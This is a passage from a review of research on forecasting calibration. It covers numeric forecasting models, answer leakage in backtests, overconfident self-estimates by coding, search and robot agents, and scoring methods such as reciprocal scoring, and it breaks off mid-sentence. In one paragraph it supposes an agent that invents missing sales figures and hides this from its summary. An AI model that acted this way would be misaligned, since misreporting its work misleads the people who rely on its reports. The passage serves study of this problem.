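Models that forecast numbers have provided better evidence on calibration at longer horizons. A time-series foundation model learns from many kinds of numerical records and can then forecast a new series, such as shop sales or blood glucose, without further training. *Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested five of these models on six data sets.

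For every future step, each model forecasts nine values. The outcome should fall below the lowest value 10% of the time, below the second lowest 20% of the time, and so on up to 90%. The researchers' calibration error is the average gap between these percentages and how often outcomes actually fall below each value. It ranges from 0 to 0.5, and they regard anything below about 0.05 as good.

For forecasts up to 64 steps ahead, the five models had errors of 0.01 to 0.08 on five of the six data sets and were not consistently overconfident or underconfident. On the sixth, monthly patent counts, all five models were overconfident and had errors of 0.15 to 0.26. Calibration generally got worse further ahead, but the error at 64 steps was still close to or below 0.05 on product reviews, shop sales and crime reports. The researchers think the models do well because their training directly rewards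 accurate percentages.

The models had more trouble forecasting further ahead than they could in one pass. The usual solution is to add the model's forecasts to the record as if they were real observations, then run the model again. The simplest version adds only the median forecast, which discards all the uncertainty around it.

Suppose a value moves up or down at random, with a variance of 1 per step, so that its variance after 256 steps is 256. A model that forecasts 64 steps at a time and feeds back only the median of each forecast uses its median for step 192 as if it were the actual value. Its forecast for step 256 therefore has a variance of only 64, and its 80% range will contain the outcome 48% of the time. If the model forecasts 16 steps at a time, the variance falls to 16 and the range will contain the outcome 25% of the time.

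More careful methods feed back several possible futures. One method keeps nine versions of the record, one for each percentage, and another follows many random paths. Adler and colleagues tested both on 256-step forecasts, using 100 paths for the second. The random paths generally gave better calibration, but all the models that reused their own forecasts were consistently overconfident. Forecasting fewer steps per pass made the overconfidence worse. With nine versions of the record and passes of 16 or 32 steps, the stated ranges in many cases contained the outcome at least 15 percentage points less often than they should have. Two models that could forecast the whole period without feeding anything back tended to be better calibrated and had no significant bias.

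This overconfidence comes from the way the forecasts are built rather than from delayed feedback, since training on old records supplies the outcomes immediately. People or language models could make the same mistake if they decided what was most likely to happen next year and then reasoned about the following year as though that guess were certain. The number of steps matters here, not the length of time they cover. In these data, 256 steps cover more than eight months of daily crime reports but only 21 hours of glucose readings.

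### When a model may already know the answer

Researchers can get long-range results quickly with a backtest, in which they ask a model about past events and compare its forecasts with what happened. However, the answers may have been in the model's training text or may turn up in a search, which creates a risk similar to human hindsight bias.

A model whose training text ends in August 2025 may have read who won an election in November 2024. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) cites evidence that telling a model to forget what happened after a given date does not make it forecast like a model that really lacks the information.

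But models do not remember everything in their training text. Yang and colleagues asked models about 100 Kalshi events from before the end of each model's training. The models remembered entertainment best and often failed on weather and politics. GPT-5 was right about every political and economic event it claimed to remember, but Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.5 Flash were wrong about almost all of the weather and political outcomes they claimed to remember. Such false memories could make a backtest score worse.

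Li and colleagues compared models' Brier scores on older and newer Polymarket questions. The models saw only the question and could not search. Some of the training dates are estimates.

| Model | Training text ends | Events settled by end of 2024 | Events settled from 30 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | March 2025 | 0.211 | 0.183 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | July 2025 | 0.196 | 0.186 |
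| Claude Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | 0.211 | 0.192 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | January 2026 | 0.220 | 0.189 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | October 2023 | 0.231 | 0.210 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | October 2023 | 0.264 | 0.234 |

If memory had helped much, the Claude models should have done better on the older events, but they did worse. This is only weak evidence that leaks are harmless, because the two groups contain different questions. The newer ones may have been easier, since the Qwen models also improved on them by 0.02 to 0.03. Three of the four Claude models were also trained on text from after 30 June 2025, which could have included some of the newer answers. The exception, Claude Opus 4.1, improved by 0.028, which is similar to the Qwen models. There is therefore no sign that memory helped, but a small effect could easily go undetected in this comparison.

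A model that can search may find the answer to a question even if the answer was not in its training data. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) gave models news extracts and limited the search to articles published before each question's creation date. Some later articles still came through, including some that effectively gave away the answer, and they removed those they noticed. A web page can also keep its original date after an editor adds the result. Chen and colleagues therefore checked their own evidence for wording that revealed the answer as well as for late dates, and found no leaks.

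The AIA Forecaster scored 0.108 in a backtest on two ForecastBench rounds, compared with 0.111 for superforecasters. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, leaks affected 1.65% of its search results. This figure doesn't measure how much the leaks improved the score. But if a system read ten results per question and leaks were independent, about 15% of questions would have at least one leak. Most leaked pages may not contain the answer, but if leaks let the system answer 3% of questions with certainty, they could account for its entire lead over the superforecasters.

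### Waiting for long-range results

Live tests such as ForecastBench and Prophet Arena avoid both kinds of leak by collecting forecasts before the outcome exists. But a live test of a ten-year forecast takes ten years, and by then newer models will have replaced the one that made it. Even the one-year forecasts from 2024, which have already resolved, were made by models that are now several generations old.

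Researchers can't use old questions to measure a current model's calibration at long horizons. Suppose a model gets a question written in 2016 about December 2026. If its training text ends in June 2026, the text can't contain the answer, but it covers almost all of the years in between, so the model's real horizon is about six months. Testing a ten-year horizon would require a model whose training text ends in 2016, and its calibration might be very different from a current model's.

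The long-range calibration of current language models is therefore largely unmeasured. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, and that researchers need to learn how their performance declines on less traditional ones. To measure calibration at horizons of several years, researchers will have to wait for the outcomes or rely on indirect evidence.

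## Measurements of AI agents judging their own long tasks

Some long-horizon tasks can be studied in minutes instead of years. An AI agent that repairs software may take dozens of steps in 15 minutes, and automatic tests then show whether the repair works. The forecast horizon shrinks to nothing as the agent works. If a long horizon were the main cause of overconfidence, the agent's self-assessment (its estimate of its chance of success) should be well calibrated by the last step. In the main studies, self-assessments were still far too high at that point.

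### Coding agents before, during and after the work

The overconfident reviews of finished solutions described earlier come from a study by Kaddour and colleagues, who also collected estimates before and during the work. Their 100 tasks came from SWE-bench Pro, a set of changes to real software projects. The changes in that set average 107 lines of code across four files. For each of three models, one copy did the work and other copies estimated its chance of success.

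Some copies saw only the task and the original code. Others read the record of the run after 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps. A final group saw the finished solution without the record. None of them could run code. The table shows their average estimates, with AUROC in brackets.

| Time of the estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
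| After 25% of the steps | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
| After 50% | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
| After 75% | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
| Finished solution | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
| Finished solution, looking for bugs | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

Average confidence fell during the work, which brought it closer to the actual success rates. But it fell on both successful and failed runs, and average confidence on the two stayed within five points. The only statistically significant link between falling confidence and the outcome was for Claude, whose confidence fell more on successful runs (46 points) than on failed ones (38 points). Stopping a run when confidence dropped would have ended many runs that were about to succeed.

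Reviewers who saw only the finished solution were much more confident still. In one task, the agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. The estimated chance of success before the work was 45%, because the change depended on the exact name of an option that the model could not look up. A reviewer who saw the plausible-looking solution put the chance at 82%, but the solution failed.

Using each model's overall success rate as the estimate for every task would have given Brier scores of 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude. The reviewers of finished solutions did worse, scoring 0.40, 0.65 and 0.36. Their AUROCs were also slightly lower than those of the estimates made before the work, but 100 tasks are too few to establish that difference. For GPT, the 95% intervals for AUROC were 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it.

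A preference for their own work does not explain the reviewers' overconfidence. In a smaller test on 25 tasks, GPT and Gemini both gave higher estimates to GPT's solutions than to Gemini's, and each was overconfident about both sets.

### Looking for bugs

Kaddour and colleagues told one group of reviewers to look for bugs in the finished solution before estimating its chance of success. In one task, the solution was a one-line change that made a library catalogue fetch an extra identifier. An ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance. The reviewer who looked for bugs noticed that a later part of the program would drop the identifier and gave the change a 25% chance, and it did fail.

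This instruction reduced expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. It also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

When most solutions fail, lowering every estimate improves calibration even if the reviewer has learned nothing. The researchers therefore compared how far the estimates fell for working and broken solutions.

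| Average fall in the estimate | GPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working solutions | 11 points | 5 points | 8 points |
| Broken solutions | 12 points | 18 points | 16 points |

For GPT, looking for bugs in effect lowered every estimate by the same amount. The simple correction curve described earlier did this better, with an ECE of 0.01. The ECE would probably be higher on new tasks, because a success rate of 35% in 100 tasks has a standard error of about five points. For Gemini and Claude, the estimates fell more for broken solutions than for working ones, which a correction curve cannot achieve. This suggests that the search found real faults, but neither result was statistically significant.

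### Agents that rate their own progress

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested ten models and settings from OpenAI and Anthropic on 499 software repairs from a related benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. After every tool call, such as opening a file or running a command, they asked the agent to estimate its chance of eventual success.

All ten models were overconfident. Most did not give better estimates as they became familiar with each task, although the researchers had expected them to. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model, became much less overconfident, while all the Claude Sonnet models became more so. AUROC was significantly higher after the work than after the first tool call for only four of the ten: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched off. Models that reasoned at length did no better than the others.

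For the Sonnet models, AUROC rose at first and then fell below its starting value. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to complete and more slowly on those they failed, so the gap between the two widened and then narrowed. For example, an agent might be 85% confident on successful runs and 65% on failed ones after ten calls, but 95% and 93% after 40 calls.

Confidence rose during the work in these Sonnet runs but fell in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment. The instructions may explain part of the difference, because Kaddour and colleagues asked their reviewers to consider whether the agent showed signs of confusion. A reviewer has more chances to find such signs in a longer record, even if the run will succeed.

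### Search agents and the last step

*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that final estimates were far more informative for agents that search the web. Five models with publicly available weights each attempted 646 questions eight times, for about 26,000 runs. Two of the three question sets, one English and one Chinese, asked for facts that are hard to find online. The third contained expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Agents could make up to 80 tool calls and stated their confidence at each step.

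Averaged over the 15 combinations of model and question set, AUROC was at most 0.60 halfway through a run, still below 0.70 after 90% of it, and 0.85 at the end. At the halfway point, measures based on the probabilities of the model's words did no better, and neither did combinations of several measures.

Agents were overconfident throughout. Only 31% of the runs succeeded, but the agents' average confidence was 77% halfway through and 65% at the end. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.46 to 0.34. At both points, it equals the gap between average confidence and the success rate, so agents were overconfident at every level of confidence, and ECE improved only because average confidence fell by 12 points.

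The halfway figures may not be a fair test of calibration, because the instructions in the main experiment defined confidence as the chance that the next step would produce useful information. An agent could be right that 77% of its searches would be useful and still answer only 31% of the questions correctly. Li and colleagues also tried two prompts that asked about the final answer, using one model and two question sets. AUROC was again low until near the end, so the poor discrimination does not seem to depend on the wording, although the size of the overconfidence might.

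### Path switching

Li and colleagues attribute the late jump to "path switching", in which agents often abandon one line of search for another. In one run, the agent had to find a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, with 70% and then 65% confidence. It then tried the Nobel Prize clue, and finally combined the clues and found Francis Bartels of Ghana. The early confidence figures applied to searches that the agent soon gave up, so they had little bearing on the final answer.

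The researchers detected switches by looking for phrases such as "let me try a different approach". They found at least one in 87% of runs on the English search questions, with an average of 8.5 per run. Confidence had almost no correlation with success before the last switch (below 0.15), but the correlation was between 0.3 and 0.5 five steps after it.

Hard questions might cause both frequent switching and poor early estimates, so Li and colleagues repeated the analysis separately for easy, medium and hard questions, using one model and the English set. AUROC rose after the last switch in every group. On hard questions, it rose from 0.49 one step before the switch to 0.74 five steps after it.

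This supports the explanation but does not prove it. The steps after the last switch also come latest in the run, when the agent has read more pages, and an agent may stop switching because it has found the answer. Early estimates were also weak on Humanity's Last Exam, where only 37% of runs contained a detected switch. The detector misses about a quarter of switches, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

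Agents working at a computer's command line were a partial exception. On TerminalBench 2.0, a set of 89 such tasks, AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.78 halfway through, depending on the model, and between 0.79 and 0.87 at the end. Li and colleagues suggest that commands leave lasting changes, such as new or altered files, so early steps limit what an agent can do later. Agents also switched approach less often on these tasks, about twice per run. But lasting changes are not enough to make early estimates informative, since changes to code also last and estimates made during the SWE-bench Pro runs were hardly better than chance for two of the three models.

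### Restarting or intervening midway

Weak early estimates make it hard to decide when to interrupt an agent. An average of 62% of Li and colleagues' runs failed. If a supervisor checked 100 such runs halfway through and flagged every one with confidence below 90%, they would catch about 60 of the 62 failures but also flag about 33 of the 38 runs that were going to succeed. At the end of the runs, the same rule would catch about 47 failures and flag only six successes.

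Li and colleagues compared two existing methods that use an agent's confidence to improve its results. One makes the agent stop to reflect and plan again whenever its confidence falls below 80%. The other lets the agent finish, then restarts the task if its final confidence is below 90%, with a note that the last answer was probably wrong. Restarting gave more correct answers for a similar number of steps, with both models tested and on all three question sets.

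This result favours one restarting method over one method of intervening midway, and a better warning signal could make intervention more useful. In another experiment, a newer model, GLM-5.1, read the record of GLM-4.7's runs and looked for signs of trouble such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through, its assessments had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the working agent's own confidence, so the record contained early signs of failure that the agent's stated confidence did not reflect. At the end, the agent's confidence had the higher AUROC, 0.93 against 0.81.

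Restarting also works well for web searches because they don't change anything. An agent that has sent emails or altered a customer database can't undo those actions by restarting, so a reliable early warning would be more useful for such tasks.

### Why the final review helped in one study and not the other

Kaddour and colleagues found that agents judged their success no better when reviewing the finished work than when estimating their chances beforehand. The AUROCs for the final reviews were 0.51 to 0.58. In Li and colleagues' main experiment, the final AUROCs for individual models and question sets ranged from 0.74 to 0.92. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, since the upper limits of the 95% intervals for GPT's and Claude's final reviews in Kaddour's study were 0.70 and 0.67, both below the lowest of Li's figures.

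The studies conflict partly because they make different comparisons. Li and colleagues found that the last estimate was better than those made along the way, but they did not ask for an estimate before the work, so they can't show how much better it was than a first guess about the whole question. Still, their AUROC of 0.85 is far above any in the other study.

The tasks also offer different evidence of success. A search agent has good reason to be confident if it finds a page matching every clue, and to doubt its success if it uses all 80 calls without finding an answer. But a software change can look complete and still fail a test the agent hasn't seen.

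The assessors had different information too. Li and colleagues' agents judged their own work and had access to everything they had seen during the run. Kaddour and colleagues' final reviewers were new copies of the model that saw only the solution and could not try it out. The command-line results suggest that this difference matters, because agents that had seen the output of their own commands judged their finished work well on technical tasks. But Barkan and colleagues' agents also had their full history, and for six of the ten, the final estimates were not significantly better than the first.

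The most plausible explanation is that an agent's final estimate is informative when the agent has seen direct evidence of success or failure, such as a confirming page or an error message. To test this, researchers could have three judges rate the same finished runs: the working agent, a new copy with the full record, and a new copy with only the result. They would also have to use the same model throughout, since these studies used different ones.

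The two studies' results are closer on calibration. ECE for estimates made after the work was 0.34 for the search agents and between 0.37 and 0.66 for ordinary code reviews. The search agents' final estimates rank runs well, so correcting them based on past results could make them both calibrated and useful, but the same correction could not do this for the GPT reviewers' estimates.

### Robots that are sure of the next movement

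Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, studied robot controllers that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These models do not state a chance of success, so the researchers averaged the probabilities that a model gave to its chosen movements and used the result as the model's confidence that it would complete the task.

Across six combinations of model version and task set, with 500 simulated trials of each, calibration improved sharply until about halfway through a trial, then levelled off or got worse. Confidence also separated successful trials from failed ones best around the halfway point.

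The late decline probably occurs because the researchers measured confidence in the robot's next movement rather than in the whole task. If a robot knocks over a bottle it was supposed to put on a rack, its chance of success may be close to zero, but its confidence in its next movement can still be high. Averaging confidence over all the steps so far made the Brier score improve throughout the task, because failed trials had lower averages. But ECE generally got worse, because even the failed trials' averages were far too high. Zollo and Zemel also averaged the starting confidence over 20 rewordings of each instruction, which reduced ECE by up to about 40% for one model.

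A supervisor could not apply these results directly, because nobody knows during a run when it is half finished. Zollo and Zemel calculated the halfway point from each run's length after it ended, and the studies of coding and search agents used the same method. Halfway is step 6 in a run that succeeds after 12 steps and step 40 in one that fails after 80. A supervisor watching both runs live would have to compare them at the same step.

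### Agents that predict their own scores

Many tasks have degrees of success. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave agents 5, 10 or 20 minutes to complete a scientific task with the help of a published specialist model. The tasks included predicting how RNA molecules fold and estimating galaxies' redshifts, which indicate their distance. In half of the configurations, the researchers told agents to predict their own scores.

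The researchers expressed the average error as a share of the gap between the specialist's score and the score the language model achieved alone. On the three tasks where the specialist was better, Qwen3.5-122B overestimated its score by 9% of that gap and Step-3.7-Flash by 7%, while Claude Sonnet 5 underestimated it by 2%. These errors look small compared with the coding reviewers' errors, but overestimates and underestimates cancel out in an average. The averages also exclude runs that ended without an answer, about a fifth of the main experiment.

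Giving agents more information made their predictions more accurate, especially when it included a full recipe for the task. Telling them to check their work made little difference, and in about three quarters of the runs without a scoring tool, they checked only the format of the answer. With a tool that scored an answer against the correct one, Qwen's average error fell from 9% to 0.2%. The tool reveals the result, so this does not test whether agents can predict their scores. But agents reported their scores accurately when they could find them out, which suggests that much of the overconfidence came from lacking a good check.

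### Does miscalibration grow with task length?

None of these studies settles whether agents become worse calibrated on longer tasks of the same difficulty. Success rates do tend to fall as tasks get longer. *InteractiveWorld* (2026) tested eight models on 120 tasks from six families. Within a family, the success rate was 43 percentage points lower on the longest tasks than on the shortest (95% interval, 29 to 58 points). If agents were equally confident at every length, their overconfidence would grow by 43 points. But this comparison covers only success, and *InteractiveWorld* does not claim that length itself caused the failures, since longer tasks may also have harder steps.

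They measured length by the number of steps in a reference solution rather than the number the agent took, which depends partly on whether it succeeds. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, studied a small model doing simulated household tasks. Before training to improve its stated probabilities, the model succeeded in 20% of attempts, but those attempts contained only about 6% of its steps, so failed attempts must have lasted about four times as long as successful ones. Sorting such runs by their actual length would make agents look very overconfident on "long tasks", even if every task were equally long at the outset.

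Hathidara also came closest to holding difficulty fixed, by comparing several attempts at the same task. In the first three steps, the untrained agent was good at telling easy tasks from hard ones (AUROC 0.83). It was much worse at telling successful from failed attempts at the same task (AUROC 0.61), though only 20 tasks had both. An AUROC that combines all tasks may therefore mostly measure whether an agent recognises hard tasks. This comparison measures discrimination, so it does not show whether calibration error grows with length.

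"Difficulty held fixed" can also mean either that each step is equally hard or that the whole task is. If each step has a 98.3% chance of success and one failure ruins the whole task, an agent completes 84% of ten-step tasks but only 50% of 40-step tasks, so the longer tasks are harder overall even though their steps are equally hard. To hold overall difficulty fixed, researchers could compare the 40-step tasks with ten-step tasks whose steps each have a 93.3% chance of success. The agent would complete half of each, so if it were more confident about one kind, length or the ease of the steps would be affecting its judgment.

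An experiment could ask agents about both kinds of task before they start. Chains of simple arithmetic like those Zhao used would let researchers control the number and difficulty of the steps. Researchers should ask each agent about only one length, since it might neglect length as students in the memory experiments neglected the delay. It might, for example, state 85% confidence whether a task has ten steps or 40.

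Agents may misjudge how long realistic tasks will take. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026), agents made large errors when estimating the duration of their own multi-step tasks, even those they completed. An agent that correctly accounts for how risk accumulates could still be overconfident if it estimates that a 40-step task will take ten steps.

### Faults that appear after the run

The studies of coding and search agents use tests or an answer key to judge whether a finished run succeeded. Real work can fail much later. Suppose an agent changes a company's billing software on 3 March. The change passes every test, and the agent gives it a 90% chance of being correct, but on 31 March the software charges some customers twice.

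The agent can revise its first estimate as new evidence arrives during the run, but it is no longer working on the task in the 28 days between the end of the run and the fault. A new run of the same model will normally start with no record of the change or the 90%, and the model will not learn from the fault unless its developers use the case in training.

Benchmarks that score solutions only by tests don't count these later faults, so they may understate overconfidence. If one in ten of the GPT solutions that passed their tests later proved faulty, the actual success rate would be 31.5%, not 35%, and the average overestimate would rise from 38 points to 41.5.

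An agent may lack access to its earlier estimates even during a run. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) compares methods of asking an agent for its confidence at every step. One method omits these estimates from the history the agent reads before its next step, while another keeps both the estimates and the reasons for them. After the run, someone must save the estimate elsewhere and connect it to the change that caused a fault. Asking a new copy of the model what it would have predicted is a poor substitute, because the copy now has information about the fault, and people in the same position show hindsight bias.

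Results that arrive promptly and stay in view can help, but only to some extent. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered language models nine programming jobs in a row, chosen so that each model could do about half of them. A model gained a dollar for each accepted job it completed successfully and lost a dollar for each one it failed. It learned the result after each accepted job, and all the earlier offers and results remained in its conversation.

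Every model was still overconfident at the ninth job, but several, including the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5, became less so and made more money, mainly by turning down more jobs. Some of the remaining overconfidence may have been reasonable after so few results. An agent whose initial confidence of 80% was based on eight successes in ten earlier jobs should lower it only to 67% after succeeding at four of the next eight. With the billing fault, the next agent would have even less to learn from unless someone told it about the fault and the original estimate.

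After a run, people may also have to rely on the agent's own summary. Reporting obstacles honestly is separate from being calibrated. Suppose an agent can't find a file of sales figures, invents the missing numbers and doesn't mention it. If it gives its work a 30% chance of being right, and 30% of such jobs are right, it is calibrated but its summary is misleading. Another agent might report every missing file and still give its work a 95% chance of being right on jobs that succeed half the time. Leaving out the obstacle also makes it harder to learn from the error later, because whoever finds the wrong sales figures can't tell from the summary that the file was missing.

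## Trials of remedies for late or missing feedback

A remedy for a shortage of outcomes may not help a judge find the cause of a failure or correct misplaced confidence. A correction fitted to past forecasts at each horizon adjusts confidence but still requires outcomes. A written record preserves old forecasts but doesn't make their results arrive sooner. Researchers have also tried to find substitutes for missing outcomes and to train AI agents on the outcomes that arrive.

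### Scoring forecasts before the outcome

The most common substitute for an outcome is other people's forecasts. Researchers call a score "intersubjective" if it compares a forecaster with her peers. Such a score is available immediately, without waiting for an outcome, and can also be less noisy than an outcome.

For example, if one forecaster gives events a 70% chance, another gives them 50%, and 70% is correct, the first scores better by 0.04 Brier points on average. But on a single event her score is better by 0.16 if it happens and worse by 0.24 if it doesn't, so she would need about 165 independent events for an 80% chance of showing that she is better. Scoring both people against a crowd's forecast gives her a lead of 0.04 on every question if the crowd also forecasts 70%, but ranks the worse forecaster first if the crowd forecasts 50%.

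*Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* tested the idea with simulations and with 894 people, who made forecasts and predicted what others would forecast. Comparisons with peers measured skill more efficiently than comparisons with outcomes. *The Wisdom of Many in Few* found that small groups chosen by such scores, and even single forecasters, could be nearly as accurate as much larger crowds.

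Finding skilled forecasters by their results takes much longer. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) recommend that an organiser with enough resources start with thousands of people, ask at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, and keep the top 2%. This does not work for someone whose questions all take years to resolve. *Full Accuracy Scoring Accelerates the Discovery of Skilled Forecasters* (Atanasov, Karger and Tetlock, 2023) offers a quicker method, and *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes a one-hour test that explains 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy. These methods help an organiser choose which forecasters to listen to, but they do not correct the forecasters' confidence.

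ForecastBench uses crowd forecasts to score AI systems on market questions that are still open. The provisional score is the squared distance between a system's forecast and the crowd's forecast from the day before, and the real score replaces it when the question resolves. The benchmark's designers justify this by arguing that crowd forecasts tend towards the truth as the resolution date approaches, but this is a weaker reason to trust the provisional score when that date is years away. A system that copies the market price will also get a nearly perfect provisional score until the price moves.

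### Reciprocal scoring

Intersubjective scores can give people a reason to work hard on questions that nobody will be able to settle for decades. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a method in which the organiser divides skilled forecasters into two groups and rewards each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. If a forecaster expects the other group to be unbiased and to work hard, her best guess about their median is also her best guess about the truth.

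The danger is that everyone settles on an easy answer. In the researchers' example, three people estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, and they win a prize only if their answers match. All three could say zero without doing any work, and none would gain by changing her answer alone. But if they know that one of them always researches the question carefully, and that careful research leads to the same answer, the others must do the research to match her.

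People also have a reason to leave out anything the other group doesn't know. The researchers propose using large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of discovering a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%.

Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on ten questions about quantities such as Covid-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices, whose answers would be known within four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to three groups and analysed the forecasts of 1,284 people. The first group competed for $100 prizes based on outcomes, and the second for prizes based on closeness to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. The third group knew that its winners would be drawn at random. Everyone forecast five percentiles for each quantity, from the 5th to the 95th.

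The table shows the median participant's error in standard deviations from the lottery group's mean, so lower figures are better.

| Group | Error of the middle value | Error of all five values |
|---|---|---|
| Prizes by lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Prizes for matching outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Prizes for matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters (17 people) | −0.87 | −0.82 |

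On the middle values, the group that aimed at the panel did as well as the group that aimed at the outcome, and both clearly beat the lottery group. But on all five values, the panel group did significantly worse than the outcome group.

The second result may not reflect better calibration, because the measure rewards narrow ranges. Karger and colleagues added up the squared distances between the outcome and each of the five values. If a temperature has a standard deviation of five degrees, a forecaster who gives five honest values has an expected total of about 283, while one who repeats the best guess five times has an expected total of 125. The group that aimed at outcomes may therefore have scored better partly because it gave narrower ranges. The experiment supports reciprocal scoring as a way to motivate accurate central forecasts over a few weeks, but it doesn't establish how the method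 affects calibration.

In a second study, the researchers asked superforecasters to predict each other's estimates of how 13 US government policies would affect deaths from Covid-19. The forecasters converged on recommendations that the researchers consider sound even in hindsight. But nobody can observe how many people would have died under a different policy, so this agreement can't establish that the estimates were calibrated.

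### When the consensus is wrong

A panel might give a 60% chance to events that happen 40% of the time. A forecaster who believes the right figure is 40% but expects the panel to say 60% will get the best reciprocal score by saying 60%.

The same problem affects any proxy. *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (2017) extends the usual scoring rules to cases where a proxy stands in for the outcome. With a squared-error score, if the proxy averages m, the expected penalty for a forecast c is (c − m)² plus an amount that does not depend on c. The best forecast is therefore m, so forecasters have an incentive to report their true beliefs only if they believe the proxy is right on average. If the proxy is wrong on average, people who get prompt feedback learn its error sooner.

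Karger and colleagues answer that it makes little sense to expect bias from people with strong track records, and that superforecasters have been surprisingly well calibrated in several large tournaments. But most questions in those tournaments were about events months away. In Halperin and Mazlish's data, economists' average forecasts overreacted most at horizons of six to ten years, so someone rewarded for predicting that average would have had to overreact too.

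The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tried intersubjective scoring over a much longer horizon. In 2022, its 169 participants forecast threats to humanity such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI, and also predicted each other's forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the top fifth of superforecasters at predicting others' forecasts put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, while the bottom fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%.

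One interpretation is that people who understand their opponents' arguments conclude that the risk is low. But people often assume that others think as they do, so anyone whose own estimate was close to the typical one would have predicted it well, with or without special insight. If the typical estimate was far too low, the wrong people would have scored better.

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) recommend supplementing outcome-based scores with intersubjective scores. The outcome-based scores would at least show when a panel's short-range forecasts are badly calibrated.

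### Milestone questions

A milestone question is about an earlier event that bears on a distant one. Like intersubjective scoring, it addresses the shortage of outcomes, but it provides a real outcome.

For example, a forecaster might give a new kind of power plant a 20% chance of being in wide use by 2050. She also gives it a 25% chance of passing a demonstration by 2028. If it passes, she will raise the 2050 figure to 50%, and if it fails, she will lower it to 10%. These numbers are consistent, because

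0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 10% = 20%.

The demonstration's result tests her 25% forecast that it would succeed, but not her forecasts of wide use, which were 50% after a success and 10% after a failure. If the real chance of wide use after a success is only 10%, her 2050 forecast should have been 10%. She could be perfectly calibrated about whether a hundred such demonstrations succeed and still overestimate the chance of wide use after a success every time.

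A milestone may also be weak evidence about the distant event, even if the forecaster's probabilities are right. If she always forecast 20% for 2050, her expected Brier score would be 0.16. If she waited for the demonstration and then forecast 50% or 10%, depending on the result, her expected score would improve to 0.13, so this milestone removes less than a fifth of the uncertainty. An organiser can use this calculation to choose between milestones, though it depends on the same untested conditional forecasts.

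The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included questions that would resolve long before 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* analysed 38 that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. The experts gave higher extinction risks than the superforecasters, both among participants who were best at predicting others' views and among those who were worst. Three years of results therefore did not show which group's forecasts for 2100 to believe.

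### A reward for honest confidence

AI developers can use a model's score to train the model as well as to evaluate it. This training addresses confidence that fails to adjust to results. It uses reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded responses more likely and penalised ones less likely.

Ordinary training on questions with known answers rewards a model only for being right, so it has no reason to admit doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a Brier penalty for the confidence the model states. Their reward is

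Y − (c − Y)²,

where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. A model with a 70% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.49 if it says 70%, 0.45 if it says 50% or 90%, and 0.40 if it says 100%. In general, if the real chance is p, the average reward is p² − (c − p)², which is highest when c equals p.

The separate point for a right answer is needed because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew was wrong and stating 0% confidence. With the point included, an honest model whose answer has probability p of being right earns p² on average, so it also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

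The same arithmetic applies when the result comes 40 steps later, but p is now the chance of eventual success given what the agent has seen so far. An honest agent might report 30% at the first step and 80% after a useful discovery.

Learning those figures is harder, however, because all 40 steps share a single result, so their scores provide less information than 40 separate outcomes would. If the real chance of success at the first step is 30%, seven in ten runs will fail, and in each of those an agent would have received a smaller penalty for saying 10% than for saying 30%. Saying 30% gives a lower penalty only on average, because saying 10% is penalized more heavily in the three runs that succeed.

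### Training an agent on the task's final result

Hathidara applied this kind of reward to Qwen2.5-7B, the small model mentioned earlier that performs simulated household tasks. The training works as follows:

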